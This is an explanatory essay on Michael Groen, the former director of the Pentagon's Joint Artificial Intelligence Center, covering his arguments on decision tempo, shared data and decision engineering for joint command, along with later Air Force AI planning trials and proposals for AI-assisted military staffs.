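# Michael Groen on Artificial Intelligence, Data and Command in Joint Warfare

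## Who is Michael Groen, and what was he put in charge of?

Michael Groen is a retired US Marine Corps lieutenant general. From 1 October 2020 until 2022 he directed the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), a Pentagon office whose job was to speed up the use of artificial intelligence across the Defense Department. In that post and since, he has argued that armed forces that still coordinate battles through phone calls, email and slides will lose to forces whose commanders work from live, shared data. His remedy is mostly common data and commanders who can say which decisions they make and what they need to know to make them.

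Most of the statements Groen is known for predate ChatGPT, and his opinions about chatbots came later. In the Pentagon of 2020 and 2021, "AI" usually meant machine learning, software that learns patterns from past examples and uses them to find a truck in a satellite image or predict which engine will fail next.

### An intelligence officer's career

Groen told Building the Base, a podcast on the defense industry, that he earned an engineering degree at Calvin College in Michigan and planned to serve three years in the Marine Corps. He stayed for more than 36 years, most of them in intelligence.

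In 2003 Groen joined the staff of the 1st Marine Division, which Major General James Mattis, later secretary of defense, led into Iraq. He began as deputy intelligence officer and became the senior intelligence officer, or G-2, only in 2004, according to his official biography, the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center's *Lieutenant General Michael S. Groen*. He also wrote a history of the division's campaign. He remembered Mattis for his foresight. Almost every day, Groen said, something happened that Mattis had predicted three days earlier, and the staff asked one another how he had known. Groen's later case for AI can be read as an attempt to give ordinary commanders some of that foresight.

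Groen was more critical of the staff work. In a talk that Breaking Defense covered in November 2020, he said that intelligence officers briefed the commander with charts they had drawn up the day before, and that the enemy had already moved by then. "We sent small units into very dangerous places, without access to current intel," he said. When such a unit came under fire, it often had to radio a headquarters and wait while it worked out how to support them.

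Groen rose to run intelligence for the whole Marine Corps, and in 2018 and 2019 he was director for intelligence on the Joint Staff, which serves the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, then General Joseph Dunford. He next went to the National Security Agency as deputy chief of computer network operations, the group that gets into foreign networks to collect intelligence. None of these jobs were in AI research. When he came to the JAIC, he had spent decades trying to get information to commanders before it was out of date, and he tended to judge AI by whether it helped with that.

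### The office he took over

The Defense Department set up the JAIC in 2018. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, its first director, ran it from the start of operations that December until he retired in 2020, and Nand Mulchandani was acting director until Groen arrived, as MeriTalk reported.

The Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC) divided its projects into two kinds, according to its website. It ran the "National Mission Initiatives" itself, and these addressed broad problems that cut across the services. "Component Mission Initiatives" were narrower projects that a single service or agency ran to solve a problem of its own, and the JAIC helped with money, data management and upkeep. The center had begun with low-stakes work, such as a wildfire-tracking tool that the National Guard later adopted, and then moved toward battlefield uses. By November 2020 its portfolio had grown to 30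 projects in six areas, from logistics to service members' health, as Tadjdeh (2020) reported in *Joint Artificial Intelligence Center Keeps Branching Out*.

Groen thought this was the wrong way to change an organization the size of the Defense Department. Five weeks into the job, he announced a new direction called "JAIC 2.0".

Mulchandani had already used the name "JAIC 2.0" for a plan to deliver tools across the Pentagon with joint warfighting as the top priority, according to Defense Daily's *DoD’s Acting AI Director Details Refined Business Model, Priorities For ‘JAIC 2.0’*. Groen kept the name but changed the emphasis. The center would still make some products, but it would mainly help everyone else make theirs. FedScoop's *‘JAIC 2.0’ moves away from building products* quoted him as wanting "a tide that raises all boats".

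His reason was that the JAIC was "not big enough to build all the AIs" the department needed, as he told Breaking Defense in January 2021. In an April briefing, transcribed in Rev's *Pentagon Briefing Transcript on Artificial Intelligence* (2021), he called the original business model "not transformational enough," since thirty good tools would leave most of the department working as before.

One of the thirty-odd projects shows what he hoped for instead. A squadron of special operations helicopters had given its mechanics tablets, so its maintenance records were already digital. The JAIC used those records to build a model that estimated, before a flight, whether an engine was at risk of failing. Groen said in Breaking Defense's *AI Can Save Taxpayers Money* (2021) that in at least one case the unit took a helicopter out of service because of the model's warning, and the mechanics found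 an engine about to fail. One correct warning is weak evidence that the model works, and Groen gave no count of false alarms or missed failures. His point was that another fleet, such as the tilt-rotor MV-22s, could retrain the same algorithm on its own data at far less cost than starting over. The other fleet would need to have its data in order, and someone would need to know that the algorithm exists, which Groen wanted to be the JAIC's job.

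### What "enabling" meant in practice

The centerpiece was the Joint Common Foundation, a cloud platform on which any Defense Department team could store and label its data, write code, and train and test algorithms. Groen's usual example was the Defense Health Agency, which had plenty of data in good condition but no environment for DevSecOps, or building software in short cycles, with security work included from the start and users trying each version. The JAIC could provide that environment, and the agency could then build its own AI.

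Groen pitched the Joint Common Foundation mainly at "disadvantaged users", those without the infrastructure or technical staff to manage alone, MeriTalk reported from a November 2020 briefing. In April 2021 he acknowledged that each service already had at least one development environment and that some had several. Despite the word "common" in the platform's name, he wanted to connect these environments rather than replace them, so that they would share data, algorithms and permission to run software on one another's networks. In a January 2021 op-ed on the JAIC's plans, he wrote that the foundation would become the base for users across the department, a role it did not yet have.

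The JAIC also advised other offices on buying AI. Groen warned that an office that wants AI but knows little about it will find a contractor willing to take its money, and will have no way to tell whether the price or the product is any good. The JAIC could point the office to vendors with a record on that kind of problem, and it began writing contracts that other offices could use.

In the defense authorization act for fiscal 2021, Congress moved the JAIC out from under the department's chief information officer and had its director report to the deputy secretary of defense, the Pentagon's second-ranking civilian. It also gave the center authority to make its own purchases. The National Security Commission on AI, which Congress had created to advise on the subject, had recommended the new reporting line. Groen said reporting to the deputy secretary gave the JAIC a better view of the department's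 priorities and more standing within the Pentagon, according to C4ISRNET's *JAIC director with flat budgets turn to AI to save money* (2021).

Groen's standing did not, however, let him order the Army or the Navy to share anything. When a reporter asked him in April 2021 which of the commission's ideas the department would adopt, he answered that the AI community "can advocate" on priorities and that the department would decide through its own process.

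### JADC2, and who built what

Much of this was meant to support a military plan called Joint All-Domain Command and Control, or JADC2. ("All-domain" means land, sea, air, space and cyberspace.) According to Seapower's *DoD Data Assistance Teams Going to Combatant Commanders in New AI Initiative*, the aim was to connect the sensors of all the services into a single network, so that commanders could share what the sensors picked up and decide faster.

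The slogan for JADC2 was "any sensor, any shooter". Suppose an Air Force aircraft spots a missile launcher, and an Army battery is best placed to hit it. Under the old arrangements, people have to relay that message between the two services' systems by phone or chat room. Under JADC2, the data would go to the battery automatically. Groen liked to widen the phrase to "any sensor and any decision maker", which fits his concerns, since most of what he cared about happens before anyone fires.

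Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin approved a JADC2 strategy on 13 May 2021. Five weeks later his deputy, Kathleen Hicks, announced an initiative to speed it up by sending data and AI specialists to the combatant commands, headquarters that each direct forces from all the services in one region or for one function. Her memo, the Department of Defense's *Accelerating Data and Artificial Intelligence for the Warfighter* (2021), set the goal of letting leaders and troops "orient, decide, and act faster than our competitors".

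A newcomer might expect JADC2 to be a thing somebody was building, with a budget and a prime contractor. Groen insisted that it was "not a program at all". It was a way of joining up what the services were building separately:

- the Army had Project Convergence, a series of field experiments in linking sensors to weapons;
- the Air Force had the Advanced Battle Management System (ABMS), its effort to connect aircraft, satellites and command posts;
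- the Navy had Project Overmatch, which was meant to do the same for the fleet.

JADC2 was supposed to fix the problem of each service building its own systems, but the effort began with each service doing just that. At a public event in March 2021 that Breaking Defense covered, Groen said the department still had "a culture of individual service development", though he thought the culture was shifting.

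Work on AI was split in the same way. On 24 June 2021 Groen told reporters that most AI for specific systems was "service-developed or service-led". The services would build and field AI for weapons, while the JAIC worked on helping commanders make better and quicker decisions and on holding the services to the department's ethical standards, according to Defense Daily's *While Military Services Develop AI for Weapons Systems*. Groen was therefore not in charge of the Pentagon's AI weapons, although headlines called him its AI chief. He focused on the headquarters, for which he proposed a method called decision engineering.

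### "Is JAIC 2.0 enough?"

In April 2021, five months after Groen announced the new course, a reporter asked him how it was going. He said the turn to helping others had been fairly successful. Then, without much prompting, he asked whether the department was moving fast enough to overcome its isolated projects or change the way it worked, and said, "Sometimes I lay awake at night and say the answer's no."

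In February 2022 the department began to merge the JAIC with the chief data officer's staff and the Defense Digital Service, a small team of software engineers, in a new Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. By June the new office was fully running and the JAIC no longer existed as a separate body. The merger made some sense given what Groen had said in Federal News Network's *JAIC driving more AI capabilities to where DoD needs them* (2021), that the teams going out to the combatant commands already drew their data people from the chief data officer and many of their AI people from the JAIC. Groen left the service at about the time of the merger. By 3 August 2022 The Cipher Brief (2022) was advertising an interview with him as a retired general and former director.

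### Where his words come from

Groen set out his ideas mostly aloud, to reporters and conference audiences, and the record is uneven. It starts with the talk at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, on 6 November 2020, and a Pentagon briefing on 24 November. The trade publication Breaking Defense ran the op-ed and a three-part interview in January 2021. He spoke to the National Defense Industrial Association that March, then gave two more Pentagon briefings, on 9 April with Robert Work, the vice chair of the AI commission, and on 24 June with the JAIC's heads of testing and of responsible AI. He gave more interviews later, both in office and after leaving it.

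The op-ed, Groen's *Uncle Sam Needs AI, ASAP* (2021), is the fullest statement from those years under his own name. Press reports need more care because reporters mixed their own explanations with his quotations. In the article on the November 2020 talk, for instance, Groen brings up the cavalry of 1914, but the long passages on the fall of France in 1940 and on John Boyd's OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act) are the reporter's. The "virtual hilltop" from which a commander could survey a modern battle, in the first part of the interview, Breaking Defense (2021), is also the reporter's image. Groen did discuss the OODA loop himself, but after he had retired.

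Rev's commercial transcript of the April 2021 briefing is nearly complete, but it attributes questions from Breaking Defense and FedScoop to an ABC reporter and renders the POM, the Pentagon's five-year budget plan, as "the Palm". Groen's exact wording is sometimes uncertain, though his meaning is rarely in doubt.

As director, Groen was seeking support for his own office and field, which gave him a strong incentive to make the danger sound close and the remedy sound ready. In November 2020, with a new administration on the way, he said he hoped incoming leaders would keep AI a priority despite pressure on budgets, according to Defense One's *More Computers Would Bring Military AI Along Faster, New JAIC Chief Says* (2020). Two months later he described AI as a place where the department could "spend money to make money".

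Groen became more outspoken after he retired, though his diagnosis hardly changed. In late 2021, responding to a former Air Force software chief who feared that the United States was losing the AI race to China, he acknowledged that the obstacles were mostly cultural but said that the department was on a good path. About three months after retiring, he no longer offered that reassurance. He told Building the Base that "tribalism" among the services was what made the US military uncompetitive, and he complained about services that refuse to share their data or work on one another's platforms.

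By then, though, he was acquiring other interests. He joined the advisory firm Beacon Global Strategies in September 2022, according to Beacon Global Strategies' *Lieutenant General Michael S. Groen (Ret.)*; one of the podcast's two hosts was a managing director there. He also joined the advisory board of Adarga, a British AI company, and a later biography, Marine Corps Logistics Command's *Michael Groen (LtGen, US Marine Corps, Ret.)*, says he works with "a range of technology companies". He therefore has a business interest in his current argument that the Pentagon should be more open to small software firms, though it counts in his favor that he was already saying much the same in uniform.

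## Why did Groen think commanders without AI would lose?

Groen's argument starts with how long a headquarters takes to process information. In January 2021 he described a large command post to Breaking Defense as tents full of people on phones and email, with dozens or hundreds more watching drone and satellite video for targets. The staff then have to compare their findings, agree on what they mean and brief the commander, which can take hours or days. By then the information is out of date. Groen added that commanders often cannot tell which of their data is good or what is missing.

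An army can manage like this as long as its enemy is just as slow. Groen worried about an enemy that gives the same work to AI and therefore acts first. The American order would then come after the situation had changed. The staff would have to start again with more to sort out, so its next decision would come even later. A side that loses this "battle of tempo", he said, will "just fall further and further behind". If the enemy can also strike through space and cyberspace, he thought the result would be "catastrophic".

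Groen opened his op-ed that month with a fictional after-action report, the review a unit writes after a fight. The force in it tries to run a campaign through chat rooms and email. Each time it works out what is happening, the fight has moved elsewhere, and soon its officers think only about what the enemy will do to them next. Because the story is invented, it is evidence only of what Groen feared.

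He also thought one slow unit could endanger the rest. In his November 2020 talk at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), which Breaking Defense's *JAIC Chief Asks* covered, he called a unit that has not built data into its decisions "the weakest link in the Joint Force". An enemy collecting data on everyone will find that unit and target it.

A large headquarters is also vulnerable because its generators and antennas give off heat and radio signals that drones and satellites can detect. Groen called such a place a "rocket magnet". An enemy with drones and accurate missiles could exploit this weakness even without AI, and the war in Ukraine has supported this part of his case. In American University's *AI is About to Radically Alter Military Command Structures* (2025), Benjamin Jensen, a CSIS researcher and Army reserve officer, cites Russia's "Graveyard of Command Posts"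 there as a warning to any headquarters that stays in one place. It is less clear whether AI is the solution, because an army can also split its headquarters into pieces and keep them moving, though it then has to coordinate them.

### The lancers

Groen began the CSIS talk with August 1914, when cavalry with lances charged machine guns. He said the officers who sent them had used trains and telephones but still had not grasped what such inventions would do to a battlefield. He feared that planning with PowerPoint against an enemy with AI would be the modern version of that charge.

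The comparison supports Groen's point that an army can own a technology for years without seeing how it changes war. It gives less support to his point about tempo, because the lancers failed against firepower, and a faster staff would not have saved them once they charged. Groen was also predicting that only one side would adapt, whereas in 1914 both sides had machine guns and both made the mistake.

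The reporter offered France in 1940 as the classic example of tempo. He said the French had more tanks, most of them better armed, but lost to German commanders who decided faster and put radios in every vehicle they could. This example is closer to what Groen had in mind, but it doesn't isolate the effect of tempo either, because the Germans also attacked through the Ardennes, where the French line was weak.

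### What a faster cycle gains

To explain why those who decide quickly win, the same reporter cited John Boyd, the US Air Force colonel who developed the OODA loop to explain dogfights in the Korean War. The loop divides a pilot's decision into four repeating steps: observe, orient (work out what the observations mean), decide and act. The pilot who completes the loop faster changes the situation while the other is still reacting to the old one.

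In an invented example, one staff needs 60 minutes for each loop and its enemy needs 20. The slow staff looks at the battlefield at 12:00 and acts at 1:00. The enemy acts at 12:20, 12:40 and 1:00, so the slow staff's order is based on a situation that three enemy moves have since changed.

On these numbers alone, however, the slow staff stays equally far behind, with information that is an hour old at one o'clock and still an hour old at five. Groen's spiral begins only if each enemy move also slows the staff down. If every move adds 5 minutes to the staff's next loop, the second loop takes 75 minutes and later ones level off at 80. If every move adds 20 minutes, the loops take 60, 120 and 180 minutes, and the staff never recovers. The collapse comes when the defender needs as long to absorb a move as the attacker needed to make it. That could well happen if the enemy is destroying radios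 and headquarters, but it is less likely if the enemy is only moving troops.

Speed helps only if the "orient" step is right. Groen explained this with Clausewitz's *coup d'oeil*, the gift some commanders have for taking in a battle at a glance. He thought AI could supply part of this gift by showing a commander the probable results of moving left or right, though he granted it would not "turn everybody into a Napoleon".

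### Which decisions he wanted to speed up

In 2020 the US Army was demonstrating speed at a much narrower task. General Mike Murray, who ran the command that develops the Army's future weapons, said its tests had cut the time between a satellite or drone detecting a target and artillery opening fire to less than 20 seconds, according to Breaking Defense's *Target Gone In 20 Seconds*.

At the desert demonstration that September, a satellite sent images to a ground station in Washington state, where a program called Prometheus picked out possible targets. Another program, FIRESTORM, weighed the terrain and the available weapons, recommended one, and made sure that two units were not about to fire at the same target. A person then approved the shot. Army officials said the old process took 20 minutes and that the new time depended on the quality of the network, according to C4ISRNET's *The Army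 just conducted a massive test of its battlefield artificial intelligence* (2020).

The equipment was far from ready for war. Murray himself spoke of "very immature technologies", and Roque (2020), who watched the demonstration for Janes, reported multiple misfires. Even so, Stars and Stripes' *In Arizona desert, the Army prepares to fight much faster* reported that one engagement took under a minute, including the commander's decision.

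Groen called the ability to hit ten targets in quick succession "awesome" but "not enough." He told the same conference, which Breaking Defense covered, that he was thinking about decisions across the whole force, such as supply, how to surge troops into a region, and in what order to move them once they arrive. In April 2021 a reporter asked him how AI might have helped with the raid that killed Osama bin Laden. Groen would not discuss that raid, but according to Rev's transcript, he worked backward from the target of any such operation to where friendly troops and civilians are, what the weather will do, whether the helicopters are fit to fly, and eventually inventory records in the Pentagon.

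Faster decisions of this kind may save less time than expected. If an operation takes 12 hours and the staff spends two of them deciding, using AI to cut those two hours to 10 minutes shortens the operation to 10 hours and 10 minutes. That is only about 15 percent less, because the trucks drive no faster. Even with artillery, the time saved can be limited. In one Army shot at a target 40 kilometers away, the shell spent longer in the air than it took to do everything from identifying the target to sending the order.

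The Army's gain was so large because the 20 minutes had been mostly staff work. Moving a division across an ocean takes weeks whatever the staff does, so AI would have to help there mainly by producing better plans, such as one that puts the right equipment on the first ship. Groen wanted better plans as well as faster ones, though "tempo" doesn't describe better plans very well. He said at CSIS that AI was "not a panacea," and he expected friction, Clausewitz's word for everything that goes wrong in war, to remain.

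### Was the enemy any faster?

The argument holds only if the opponent would decide more quickly. In April 2021 Groen pointed to China's declared aim of dominating AI by 2030 and to the pipeline that takes inventions from Chinese companies straight into the armed forces. This was good evidence of ambition but little evidence of how fast a Chinese headquarters works.

At the same briefing, Robert Work said his commission had divided AI into six parts. It judged the United States ahead in talent, hardware and algorithms, and China ahead in data, applications and integration, meaning a coherent strategy for putting the parts together. Work concluded that the United States led overall because the three parts where it was ahead mattered most, although he thought China could catch up in algorithms within five to ten years. But a headquarters gets faster mainly through good data, useful applications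 and systems that fit together, so by Groen's own reasoning China led in the parts that mattered most to a commander. Groen would not say who was ahead. He described the contest as one between China's organizational efficiency and American innovation, and said it was very hard to measure.

By early 2025 Groen had become more skeptical about China. He argued in The Cipher Brief's *Expert Q&A* that AI depends on information moving freely, and that people cannot innovate quickly if they keep checking whether a party official approves. He took China's repeated exercises around Taiwan as a sign of rote training, since troops who cannot think their way through an operation have to rehearse it over and over. He also said China lacked mature command and control.

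The point about exercises is weak, since any army would rehearse a landing on that scale, and the Allies rehearsed for months before D-Day. But if Groen was right about command and control, his earlier warning is weaker, because a Chinese staff with those faults would not easily outperform an American one. He seems to have seen the danger of complacency. "They might be good enough," he said, noting that Huawei dominates global telecommunications without the most advanced chips. Events soon after the interview fit his warning about chips better than his theory about closed societies. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a free chatbot that it said could compete with American ones at a fraction of the cost.

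China might also win the battle of tempo by slowing down American staffs, even if its own are not fast. Jensen and Strohmeyer (2025) write in *Rethink Napoleonic Staff* that Chinese doctrine aims to paralyze US decision networks with cyberattacks, jamming and long-range strikes. Losing data links would hurt a force that relies on live data more than one that still works by phone and paper map. Murray expected the same problem and doubted that the Army would ever have "wide open pipes" for its data in a war.

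### Software against human planners

American officers now commonly believe that the side that decides faster will win. Goodrich (2026), in *LANPAC 2026 Panel Emphasizes the Importance of Decision Superiority*, reported this belief as one of the main trends from an Army panel in Honolulu in May 2026. The Air Force has done the most to measure decision speed, in a series of trials in Las Vegas called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH).

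In the August 2025 trial, software and people both had to choose which aircraft and weapons to use against given targets. Major General Robert Claude said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* that the software produced a course of action in 10 seconds and the people took 16 minutes. But some of the software's plans were not viable, such as those that called for infrared-guided weapons in cloudy weather.

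The Air Force's own announcement was more positive, as The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* noted. According to the U.S. Department of War, as the Defense Department now also calls itself, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, with accuracy on par with people's. That is about 300 solutions per problem. In one case, 70 percent of a tool's recommendations were valid. At that rate, about 90 of every 300 would be bad, and someone would have to find them, which would take time not included in the 10 seconds.

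The software did much better in the next trial, in September 2025. Six companies and one Air Force team brought tools, and the human planners came from the United States, Canada and Britain. Henley reported in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that the tools produced plans in under a minute, while people took around 19 minutes. Evaluators judged 97 percent of the best tool's plans viable and tactically valid, compared with 48 percent of the human plans.

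The human score of 48 percent is low enough to raise doubts about the test, and the conditions help explain it. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the series, said in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026) that the organizers had deliberately pushed people outside their normal training and put them under time pressure. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of briefing papers, and the people, unlike the software, forgot parts of them. The company behind the best tool had also cleaned up all the data beforehand, which supports Groen's view that speed requires shared, orderly data. Generating courses of action is also only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model for making an executable plan.

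The September trial also did not show whether the tools still had trouble with clouds. The simulation could not fully include weather, so staff added events such as airfield closures by hand.

In May 2026 the Air Force linked three steps for the first time: working out what could be done about a target, matching weapons to it, and building the full plan. One captain said his team could now finish five or six taskings in the 50 minutes to an hour that a single one had taken a week earlier (Henley, 2026, *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*). The team had also had a week's practice, which may explain some of the improvement. Ohlund told DefenseScoop that analysis of the data was still under way, but early trends pointed to much faster decisions (*Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*).

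Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* describes the July 2026 run but gives no figures for speed or quality. The scenarios included rules of engagement that changed as the crew worked. Ohlund said the future of battle management "isn't just about accelerating our reaction time". He wanted operators to practice weighing trade-offs in problems with no perfect answer, which is close to what Groen had asked for in 2020.

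It is harder to test whether faster planning wins wars. The best evidence so far comes from the US campaign against Iran in 2026. American forces reportedly struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and the admiral in charge said that AI had helped cut work that once took hours or days to seconds, according to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* (2026). The head of Air Force Special Operations Command said that threat warnings now reached cockpits in two or three seconds, down from 20 or 30 minutes. Groen remembered the same problem from Iraq, where units went into danger without current intelligence. But the United States was far stronger than Iran, so the campaign cannot show how much of its success came from speed, or what would happen against an enemy with similar tools.

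### Smaller staffs

If large headquarters are slow and easy to hit, the obvious remedy is to shrink them. Jensen and Matthew Strohmeyer sketched three ways to do this with AI agents, software that can carry out a series of tasks toward a goal. Their Networked Staff keeps today's sections, such as intelligence and logistics, and gives each one an agent. In the Relational Staff, teams of agents draft competing plans and the commander chooses among them. In the Adaptive Staff, a small group of people steers agents through a continuous cycle of planning, acting and revising.

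Jensen and Strohmeyer tested each design against a blockade, a missile campaign and a landing, all drawn from Chinese doctrine. The Adaptive Staff performed best, which led them to conclude that "tempo beats mass".

Their evidence is weaker than the slogan suggests. Experienced officers took part in three workshops, but the language models ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude scored the staffs, which were themselves built around language models. Jensen and Strohmeyer disclose in *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations* that the Pentagon office that absorbed the JAIC supported the work and that Strohmeyer works for Scale AI. Scale AI makes planning software for the military, so it stands to gain if staffs shrink in this way.

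*AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes a wargame at the US Army War College in July 2025 in which a team asked Scale AI's Donovan system for a plan early in the game. The plan looked sound but ignored limits on resources, and the players took 30 minutes to notice. Even then, one of them objected, "The machine said it was okay." The team nearly lost the game because of the delay.

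In Boyd's terms, the software had sped up deciding but made orienting worse. Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal, and Donovan was using GPT-4o, a 2024 model that is now well out of date. Newer models should make fewer mistakes of this kind, but I don't expect that to end the deference, since people have more reason to trust a system that is usually right.

### The other lesson of 1914

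In the 1960s, the historian A. J. P. Taylor popularized a rival reading of 1914, in which the armies moved too fast. The great powers had built their mobilization plans around railway timetables, and each feared that its enemies would be ready first. Germany planned to defeat France before Russia could gather its full strength, so every day of Russian mobilization made the German plan less likely to work. Russia ordered general mobilization on 30 July. Germany gave it 12 hours to stop and declared war on 1 August, which left diplomats almost no time. Other historians reply that leaders in Berlin and Vienna chose to risk war, and that the timetables only made them act sooner.

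If Taylor was even partly right, the comparison is awkward for Groen, who wanted AI to help get troops to the front quickly. But a staff able to redo its deployment plan in hours might have given the Kaiser the choice of sending the army only against Russia. When he asked for this on 1 August, his chief of staff, Moltke, replied that the deployment had taken a year to prepare and that nobody could improvise another. Groen also warned in 2020 that misused AI could bring "rapid escalation and strategic instability", so he knew that speed could be dangerous.

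Still, a government that can change its plans in hours has more time to talk only if it believes the other side will wait. If both sides can move within hours, each has a reason to go first, however good its staff work is.

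## How did he propose to build command on data?

Groen thought many commanders were wrong to wait for AI to arrive as a finished product. In January 2021 he told Breaking Defense that people in the Defense Department still expected someone to "bring a big box of AI and set it on my desk". They expected this partly because the department usually spends years refining what it wants, gathers a large budget and pays a contractor to build it.

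"JADC2 is not an IT system," Groen said. "It is a warfighting system." He meant that officers had to decide how they wanted to fight before engineers could know what to connect. The services would start using tools as soon as they worked and connect them as they went. The people who already did a job would help build the tool for it. Intelligence analysts, for example, would explain how they find a target in drone video, and artillery officers would explain how they choose a gun.

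### Decision engineering

The JAIC called its method "decision engineering". It went roughly in this order:

1. Commanders name a decision they want to make better.
2. They work out what data should drive it.
3. They find out who holds that data and what is missing.
4. They get the missing data, while a data scientist helps them chart how it should reach the person deciding.
5. Only then does an AI specialist build the software.

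In his op-ed, Groen argued that commanders should start the work themselves. He wrote that anyone who could make better decisions by knowing "X" should find a way to make X readily available.

One of his examples was artillery resupply. Different organizations would each publish a live feed of targets, guns, ammunition convoys, or the depots where those convoys refuel. He gave no figures, so the ones here are invented. Suppose a supply officer has one loaded convoy and two gun batteries.

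- The gun feed shows that Battery A has 120 shells and fires 40 an hour, so it will run out in three hours. Battery B has 200 and fires 50 an hour, which gives it four. The convoy should go to A.
- The target feed shows new targets within B's range, so B will have to fire 100 shells an hour. It now has only two hours left, and the convoy should go to B.
- The convoy feed puts the trucks 90 minutes from B, which is soon enough, but they are low on fuel.
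- The depot feed shows that the nearest depot with fuel adds 45 minutes. The shells will arrive 15 minutes after B runs out.

The officer can now tell B to slow to 80 shells an hour, which would stretch its stock to two and a half hours. Without the depot feed, B would have found out about the delay when it ran out of shells.

A spreadsheet could do these sums without AI once the feeds exist. Machine learning would mainly help to forecast how fast B will fire. Much of Groen's plan for AI was a plan for organizing data, and he was open about that, saying that if a staff lacked the data, "let's start there".

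### Whose number counts?

At a November 2020 conference that Breaking Defense covered, Groen said an "AI-ready" system needed a dependable flow of data from thousands of sensors and enough computing power to develop algorithms. Troops in the field also had to be able to adapt the feeds and tools to their own needs.

For each kind of data, such as the position of friendly units or the weather, he then asked who the authoritative source was, meaning the one everybody agrees to treat as correct. He also asked whether that source knew it had that role.

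Suppose Battery B's sergeant counts 200 shells, but a headquarters database still shows 260 because nobody has entered the morning's firing. By the headquarters figure, B can fire for more than two and a half hours, and the convoy seems to arrive in time. The sergeant's count is the right one to use, but it will soon be wrong too if the sergeant updates it only at the end of a shift, unaware that a program relies on it all day.

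Groen called this "the business of commanders" and said they could not leave it to network engineers. He had a point, because an engineer can connect the sergeant's count to the network but cannot order the sergeant to keep it current.

### Architectures before applications

At the Pentagon briefing on 9 April 2021, Groen adapted an old military saying about tactics and logistics. He said that "amateurs talk about applications and professionals talk about architectures and networks", according to Rev's transcript. He used "architecture" to mean the shared data, networks and computing that applications run on.

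Groen wanted the base to be a common, secure environment in which data was shared, authoritative and available. The services' linked development environments would draw on it and share tools in containers, which package a program with everything it needs to run so that it works the same way on different computers. A network of operating platforms would run the finished tools in the commands. If an Army team built the resupply tool, the Marines could adapt it and run it on their own network without seeking security approval from scratch. In April 2021 the department was still linking the development environments, and Groen described the operating network as the next step.

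Groen's answer to a reporter's question about the bin Laden raid shows why he put data before applications. The reporter had suggested using AI at the target, for tasks such as recognizing faces and calculating the height of the compound's walls. Groen talked instead about the data behind any operation, such as the weather. Pilots, planners and mechanics all need the same forecast. If their applications use different weather data, they may prepare for different conditions, and a better face-recognition program would not fix that.

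The raid partly supports him. One helicopter crash-landed in the compound because warm air and the solid outer walls reduced its lift. Weather and aircraft performance are the kind of data Groen wanted everyone to share. But the team had rehearsed at a mock-up with chain-link fencing instead of solid walls, so the planners hadn't thought to ask how the walls would affect lift. Decision engineering is weak here because it finds only the data that people already know they need.

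Robert Work, who shared the podium, doubted that AI would have made much difference to the raiding force. He thought it would have helped more beforehand, by searching social media and other data for proof that bin Laden was there.

### Why he blamed institutions

Groen saw culture and process as the biggest barriers to adopting AI, *JAIC Chief* reported (Waterman, 2021). He rarely complained that the technology was missing. At a conference covered in C4ISRNET's *JAIC director*, he said the Pentagon's biggest competitive threat was "our own obsolescence". He said he could get whatever services he wanted on his iPhone in the Pentagon parking lot, but "I can't do any of that on a defense network."

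Groen joked to The Cipher Brief in 2025 that the Pentagon has five sides so that each service can back into a corner and protect its data and money from the others. He traced this tribalism to the services' history of buying things such as tanks, ships and airplanes. He said they now needed to buy "integration", which raised questions such as whether the Air Force would let the Marine Corps use its data for a particular algorithm.

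Services can be tribal about data without being petty, because a service that shares its data pays to clean it and takes the blame if it leaks, while another service gets much of the benefit. Groen's joke about money fits this explanation well.

However, some of the obstacles are legal or diplomatic. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, interviewed officials from all 11 combatant commands for its report *Defense Command and Control* (2025). Officials blamed some of the longest delays on moving data between classification levels. A military department's power to classify its data does not let it make the transfers needed to share that data. The United States may have data-sharing agreements with both Australia and Japan, but even a Pentagon culture friendlier to sharing would not let it put them on the same network unless they also agreed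 to share with each other.

### Data teams and experiments

At the April briefing, Work recommended an AI team at every combatant command. Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks's initiative that June similarly sent "operational data teams" to all 11 commands to catalog their data and automate the feeds behind their decisions, with AI specialists to help streamline the work. This was a form of decision engineering in which the specialists would work near the people whose decisions they were trying to improve.

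The initiative also drew on the Global Information Dominance Experiments (GIDE). US Northern Command, which defends North America, had begun them in December 2020. According to the US Department of War, the first experiment was a digital tabletop exercise that tested AI warnings of a major power's force movements and shared them among several commands.

The third experiment, in July 2021, involved all 11 commands and simulated a threat to supply routes such as the Panama Canal. AI cut the commander's decision cycle from days to minutes in some instances, according to Defense One's *AI Gives ‘Days of Advanced’ Warning in Recent NORTHCOM Networked Warfare Experiment* (2021). General Glen VanHerck, who led Northern Command, explained in The War Zone's *The Pentagon Is Experimenting With Using Artificial Intelligence* that an analyst might never have looked at a given satellite image in the past,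 but somebody could now do so within minutes. So the days of warning came from noticing evidence sooner, which is more plausible than software predicting an enemy's plans. Much of the experiment remains classified, so outsiders cannot tell how many of the warnings were false.

Groen valued the experiments because they started with a command's problem and then built something to solve it. The Pentagon later took over the series and ran an experiment every 90 days, while ordinary exercises come every 12 to 18 months. In CSIS's *Scaling AI-enabled Capabilities at the DOD* (2024), Colonel Matthew Strohmeyer, who led the experiments before he wrote about AI staffs with Jensen, described how software engineers sat beside officers, who told them on the spot what worked and what did not. In early 2024 Hicks announced that the 2023 experiments had produced a "minimum viable capability", or first usable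 version, of the plan, which the department now called CJADC2.

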